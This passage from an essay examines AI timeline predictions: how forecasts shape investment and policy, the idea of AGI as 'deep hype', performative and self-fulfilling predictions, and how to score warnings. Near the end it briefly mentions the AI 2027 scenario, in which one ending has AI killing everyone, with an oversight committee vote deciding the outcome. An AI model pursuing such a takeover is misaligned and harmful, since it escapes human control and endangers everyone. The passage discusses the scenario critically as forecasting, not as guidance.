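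People who volunteer predictions still seem to differ from those who answer survey questions. AI Impacts compared seven more recent surveys with public statements by similar groups. About half of the surveys gave later dates than the statements, and the rest gave similar ones. Overall, the survey dates seemed to be about a decade later. The true gap may be larger, because someone who publicly predicts AI by 2060 may expect it sooner. Public predictions are therefore good evidence of what a profession's most vocal members want others to hear, but a poor guide to what the profession as a whole believes.

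### Weather forecasts also come from the present

The main objection to Grunwald's argument is that a forecast made from present knowledge can still be accurate. Meteorologists can't observe tomorrow's weather, but they apply physics and some simplifying assumptions to today's measurements and are often right. Grunwald himself mentions that people use tomorrow's forecast when they plan a hike, which makes sense only if they can learn about the weather from it, and not just about meteorologists. Augustine's remark also supports the objection, because the present signs of a future event may be very reliable.

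Grunwald's conclusion therefore requires the condition he stated in 2015, that neither forecasts nor scenarios succeed in guiding us, as well as the premises that nobody can observe the future and that people build their pictures of it from what they have now. With that condition, the conclusion applies to far fewer predictions. For example, the AI 2025 survey's median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath would have served a planner well, even though they also reflected recent news about OpenAI's model o3. Predicted dates for human-level AI fitted the condition much better in 2012, when Armstrong and Sotala found that gaps of fifty years between predictions were common.

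Grunwald doesn't always keep to the condition. He writes that trend extrapolations provide no knowledge of what the future will be like, and are better used to draw attention to present problems. The first claim is true only if knowledge has to be certain, a standard that would also rule out tomorrow's weather forecast. If a well-founded expectation counts as knowledge, extrapolations can provide it. According to Albright, the 1967 forecasts about computers succeeded because they followed steady trends.

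Even with the condition, "exclusively" is too strong. When predictions are fifty years apart, a planner may be unable to tell which one to trust, but one of them may still be right, and for good reasons. In 2011, when predictions disagreed this widely, Shane Legg gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. His listeners could have learned something about him from this, including his willingness to sound eccentric, but they could also have learned something about the 2020s, because his estimate now looks much better than most of the alternatives.

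## What do dated predictions do before their date arrives?

Armin Grunwald treats predictions as evidence about the people who make them, but predictions also change what people do, often years before anyone can grade them. An investor who expects AGI by 2030 may buy shares today, and a government that expects the same may start drafting a law. A date makes that expectation easier to act on because people can work out how much time they have.

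### Attracting money and people

The sociology of expectations studies how promises about a technology affect its development. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) points out that promises matter especially before a product reaches the market, when somebody has to keep funding work of unproven value. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) describes a feedback loop in which a promise attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the technology more likely to succeed.

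One of those colleagues, Harro van Lente, had explained in a 1993 thesis how a promise can turn into a requirement. Engineers say that a technology will achieve something. If enough people accept this, the goal goes onto shared agendas, and a company that doesn't work on it starts to look like it is falling behind. Van Lente's later paper *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* stresses that people also form and spread expectations informally, so a remark in an interview may matter as much as a commissioned report.

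In *Fictional expectations and the crisis of contemporary capitalism*, the sociologist Jens Beckert (2016) applies a similar idea to the whole economy. Investors, workers and consumers have to make decisions without knowing the results, so they act as if some picture of the future were true. Beckert calls these pictures "fictional expectations" because they go beyond what anyone can know at the time, not because they are false. Since people act on their expectations, anyone with something to gain has a reason to influence those expectations.

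Two of Beckert's cases show that such influence has limits. In July 2012, during the euro crisis, the president of the European Central Bank, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes to preserve the euro". Interest rates on Greek and Portuguese government debt fell significantly straight afterwards. Draghi's promise was credible because the bank had the means to back it. The 1999 book *Dow 36,000*, which had no such backing, predicted that the Dow Jones index of US shares would rise from 10,600 to 36,000 within six years. In 2005 the index was only around 10,700. The head of an AI laboratory is between these two cases, controlling some but not all of what the prediction depends on.

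AI companies have raised enormous sums while promising AGI. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) cites OpenAI's April 2025 funding round, in which investors led by SoftBank offered up to $40 billion, explicitly to support AGI research. The promise of AGI was therefore part of OpenAI's pitch to investors. But OpenAI also had a popular product and fast-growing revenue, so we can't tell how much of the money that promise attracted. We also can't tell whether any particular date made a difference.

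Predictions can also steer people away from a career. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. Hospitals evidently ignored this advice, and today's shortage of radiologists would be worse if they had followed it.

### Coordinating research

Moore's law is the best-known prediction to have coordinated an industry. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year until 1975. In 1975 he changed the rate to every two years. By the 1990s the chip industry was publishing roadmaps that assumed continued rapid progress and listed the problems engineers had to solve by particular years. Makers of lenses, chemicals and design software could then prepare for the same generation of chips, and each company had a reason to keep to the schedule because it expected the others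 to.

Moore's law stayed roughly accurate for decades, partly because the chip industry used it as a timetable. Its success is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for the idea that technological trends continue by themselves. This matters for people like Ray Kurzweil who base predictions on such trends.

Coordination also has a drawback. Lösch, Böhle and colleagues (2019) argue in *Technology Assessment of Socio-Technical Futures* that every shared picture of the future favours some options over others. For instance, planners who assume that cars will always dominate traffic may never consider the alternatives.

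### Warning and answering hype

At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman warned about the dangers of AGI. The AI critic Gary Marcus replied that those dangers were still distant, because "we're not that close to artificial general intelligence, despite all of the media hype". They disagreed partly about timing, and timing affects which laws are most urgent. Rodney Brooks also responds to hype, but with "no earlier than" dates that a grader can check.

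People who warn of a disaster usually hope their prediction will fail, unlike people who promise a technology, who want theirs to come true. So we can't judge a warning only by whether the disaster happened.

### Near and remote at the same time

Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI is a case of "deep hype". Ordinary hype tends to collapse within a few years, once people are disappointed. In deep hype, the promise is that a technology will transform civilisation at some uncertain time. Nobody can check that promise now, so the attention and investment can continue. The paper describes nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain the hype, including uncertainty about what AGI means, what people would use it for and when it will arrive.

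On this account, predicted dates make AGI seem both near and remote. Investors have to hurry and regulators should keep out of the way because AGI is near, yet nobody has to explain why it isn't here because it may be decades off. In September 2024, for example, Altman suggested that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, might be "a few thousand days" away. Counting in days makes it sound close, but 2,000 days from then is early 2030, and 5,000 days is 2038.

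The paper's other examples fit less well. It contrasts Shane Legg's 50% chance of AGI by 2028 with statements by Dario Amodei, who said it could come as early as 2026 or much later, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who expected it to begin around 2030. These three people don't all mean the same thing by AGI, so their predictions don't contradict each other. Belsunces Gonçalves also writes that shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles, but doesn't compare the dates of predictions with those of funding rounds. Legg, at least, was still giving essentially the same estimate more than a decade after he first made it.

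The evidence consists of statements and documents from prominent people in AI. Belsunces Gonçalves gives no rule for selecting them and used ChatGPT to help find some of the sources. The paper also wrongly places an open letter of 22 March 2023, which called for a pause in training powerful AI systems, six days after the Senate hearing. The letter came nearly eight weeks before the hearing. Evidence like this can show that industry leaders sometimes talk the way the paper describes, but not how typical such statements are or whether they caused anyone to invest.

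The theory is also hard to test, because it fits both near dates, which create urgency, and distant ones, which delay the day when people can check. Similarly, the paper counts both optimism and warnings about AGI as hype. The theory works best for vague promises, because critics can check a promise with a firm date once that date arrives. Amodei predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code, and within six months anyone could check whether he was right.

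### Claiming authority

People who describe a technology's future may also be claiming the right to decide that future. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, looks for such claims in two essays that company leaders posted on their personal websites: Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (23 September 2024, about 1,000 words) and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024, about 10,000 words).

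Barkett finds the same four moves in both essays. The writers distance themselves from hype and then make sweeping predictions. They present advanced AI as the next step in human history. They mention risks but don't let them change the conclusion. They make companies like theirs seem indispensable while saying almost nothing about commercial interests. Amodei, for example, criticises people who talk about AI like "a prophet leading their people to salvation", then predicts that powerful AI could bring 50–100 years of biological progress in 5–10 years. Those 5–10 years begin only when powerful AI arrives, so the prediction sounds precise but has no deadline.

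Since rival companies have reasons to sound different, Barkett concludes that the similarities come at least partly from the position OpenAI and Anthropic share. Two essays can't establish this. We would also need essays by people in other positions, such as academics with nothing to sell. If those essays had the same features, the explanation might be that people generally write about the distant future this way. Barkett accepts that imitation and market pressure may also have contributed. The study shows how two leaders claimed authority, but Barkett acknowledges that it has no evidence of how readers reacted.

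Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, find similar claims outside the AI companies. They compared one manifesto from each of three groups: people who fear that AI will cause human extinction, people who want to speed AI up, and critics who focus on its current harms. They argue that all three groups present AI's path as largely fixed, and so narrow the range of policies that governments consider. One text per group is thin evidence for this, and their own findings partly contradict it. The manifesto from the first group, written by MIRI, calls for countries to halt or strictly regulate AI development, which makes sense only if people can still change that path.

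### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) quotes his definition, in which a false belief leads people to act in a way that makes it true. In Merton's example, a sound bank fails because depositors think it is failing and withdraw their money. Beckert describes a real case from 1997, when investors took Thailand's economic problems as a sign of trouble elsewhere in Asia. They pulled their money out of countries such as Korea, creating the difficulties they had feared. A self-defeating prediction leads people to act in a way that makes it false. For example, if a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers may switch to it and fill it up.

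In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because people react to published forecasts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, describe how three scholars answered him in 1954. One of them was Herbert Simon, who three years later predicted that a computer would become chess champion. Simon considered election forecasts, which can make voters join the winning side or rally to the underdog. He showed that if the result changes without sudden jumps as the forecast changes, at least one possible forecast will still be right after it is published.

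Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought the problem into machine learning in an earlier paper also called *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely. The bank's records will then seem to confirm its prediction.

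Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that forecasters can predict well in two ways, by learning about the world or by steering it towards the prediction. AI company leaders can do both. When Amodei said that AI was writing 90% of the code at Anthropic, as he had predicted, he was describing a company he ran. A correct prediction of this kind may reflect the forecaster's control as much as their foresight.

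### Scoring a successful warning

Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that an AI system has a 60% chance of causing a serious accident this year if nobody intervenes. The forecaster publishes this figure, the developer adds safeguards, and the chance falls to 20%. The forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is now

(0.6 − 0.2)² + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

Someone who said 50% would expect to score 0.25, and a rival who waited for the safeguards and then said 20% would expect 0.16. After a hundred such warnings, there would be about 20 accidents instead of 60, and the forecaster would look badly overconfident despite having helped to prevent the rest.

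If the forecaster had published 20% from the start, and that low figure had prompted no safeguards, the risk would have stayed at 60% and the expected score would have been even worse, at 0.40.

A forecast between 20% and 60% can be accurate. Suppose each percentage point added to the forecast in that range leads the developer to reduce the risk by one point. A forecast of 40% then produces a risk of exactly 40%, with an expected score of 0.24. This is the kind of forecast that Simon proved must exist. But it leaves twice as much risk as the forecast of 60%, so the more accurate forecast does less good. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters can always find calibrated predictions for events they influence, even where people's reactions jump suddenly, but that these predictions can be poor.

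A forecaster who cared only about the score wouldn't publish 40% either. Publishing 43% produces a risk of 37% and gives the best expected score, about 0.237. This forecast is slightly dishonest, because the forecaster knows the risk will be 37%. It scores better because an event is easier to predict when its probability is further from 50%.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this problem is general. When forecasts influence events, the forecast with the best expected score is usually not an honest one. For yes-or-no questions, they can design scoring rules that make it as close to honest as they like, if the forecaster's influence is limited. They also prove that this is impossible for questions with more than two outcomes, such as the year AGI will arrive.

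Even an honest forecaster may have several accurate forecasts to choose from. In one example, a newspaper publishes the chance of a run on a bank, and because readers react to the forecast, 10%, 60% and 90% would each turn out to be accurate if published. The forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected Brier score of 0.09, so the score gives the newspaper no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, which would probably save the bank.

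A fairer way to grade warnings is to ask for two forecasts in advance, one assuming people act on the warning and one assuming they don't, and score only the forecast whose condition was met. In the accident example, that is the 20% forecast. This leaves the original 60% forecast untested, so forecasters who say their warning prevented a disaster should also have to show that somebody acted on it.

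### Should anyone grade *AI 2027*?

*AI 2027* is both a forecast and a warning. It has two endings, one in which humanity flourishes and one in which AI kills everyone. Saffron Huang, who studies AI's effects on society at Anthropic, discusses the scenario in a Reboot conversation, *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. She says its writers aimed for predictive accuracy but hoped the events would not happen, and that they called it a forecast rather than a recommendation.

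Daniel Kokotajlo told Huang that the authors didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy but doubted they had enough influence to create one. They wanted a broad public debate instead of leaving decisions to a few powerful people. They planned to publish policy recommendations later, because these would make more sense once readers understood where AI was heading by default.

Huang thinks Kokotajlo underrates his own influence. In Huang's view, the smooth story and the emphasis on the authors' forecasting credentials make the near future look inevitable, especially to people new to the subject. Huang would have preferred a scenario that showed readers where they could change the outcome, and mentions a friend in AI safety who found the published one discouraging.

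The scenario does include one such point, when an oversight committee votes on whether to slow down, and the vote determines which ending follows. Huang objects that this puts everyone's fate in the hands of one or two committee members. That is a good criticism of *AI 2027* as a call to action but a weaker one of it as a forecast, because forecasters who think a handful of people will decide the outcome should say so.

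Nobody in the conversation has evidence of the scenario's wider effects, and even their direction is unclear. An early date may lead one reader to support regulation, another to invest in AI companies, and a government to believe it is in a race it has to win.

It is still right to grade *AI 2027*, because its authors presented it as a serious forecast. Huang's interviewer suspected that they would respond to a missed date by saying the general trend still held. Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo have since published numerical grades, including bad ones, and have worked out later dates for the rest of the story. They have been much more open to correction than the interviewer expected, though they have kept the general trend.

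Graders should treat parts of the scenario differently. The figures for 2025, such as benchmark scores and company revenue, are ordinary predictions. Publishing the scenario is unlikely to have changed the actual results much within a few months, so the usual scoring methods are fair.

The catastrophe is harder to grade. If it hasn't happened by its date, the grade depends first on whether AI had reached the abilities that cause it in the scenario. If AI hadn't, and nobody had deliberately slowed development, the forecast was wrong or too early, and the warning deserves no credit for preventing the catastrophe. If AI had reached those abilities but governments or companies had brought in strict controls, the scenario may have helped prevent the catastrophe it predicted. Evidence for this would include officials citing the scenario when they made their decisions.

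### Does a motive count against a prediction?

Many people who predict AGI stand to profit if others believe them. That is a good reason to expect bias, but it doesn't determine when AI will reach a milestone. Belsunces Gonçalves comes close to dismissing their predictions because of these interests, treating AGI as a fiction that serves investors and technology companies. Barkett is more careful, and writes that the point isn't that Altman and Amodei are wrong.

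Suppose we think that a milestone has a 30% chance of arriving by a certain date, and then the head of an AI company predicts that it will. If this person would have said the same thing whatever the facts were, we have learned nothing, and the chance is still 30%. It doesn't fall just because the speaker has a motive. Now suppose that the person had a 90% chance of making the prediction if the milestone was going to arrive on time and a 60% chance if it wasn't. The probability of the milestone then rises to

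(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 39%.

Even a heavily biased prediction can therefore provide some evidence, especially when it comes from someone who has seen systems the public hasn't. A listener who knows the usual size of the bias can also correct for it. Benjamin Todd's rule of thumb is to allow company leaders up to three times as long as they promised. Someone who applied it would have had a better idea of what was coming than someone who ignored the promises because of who made them.
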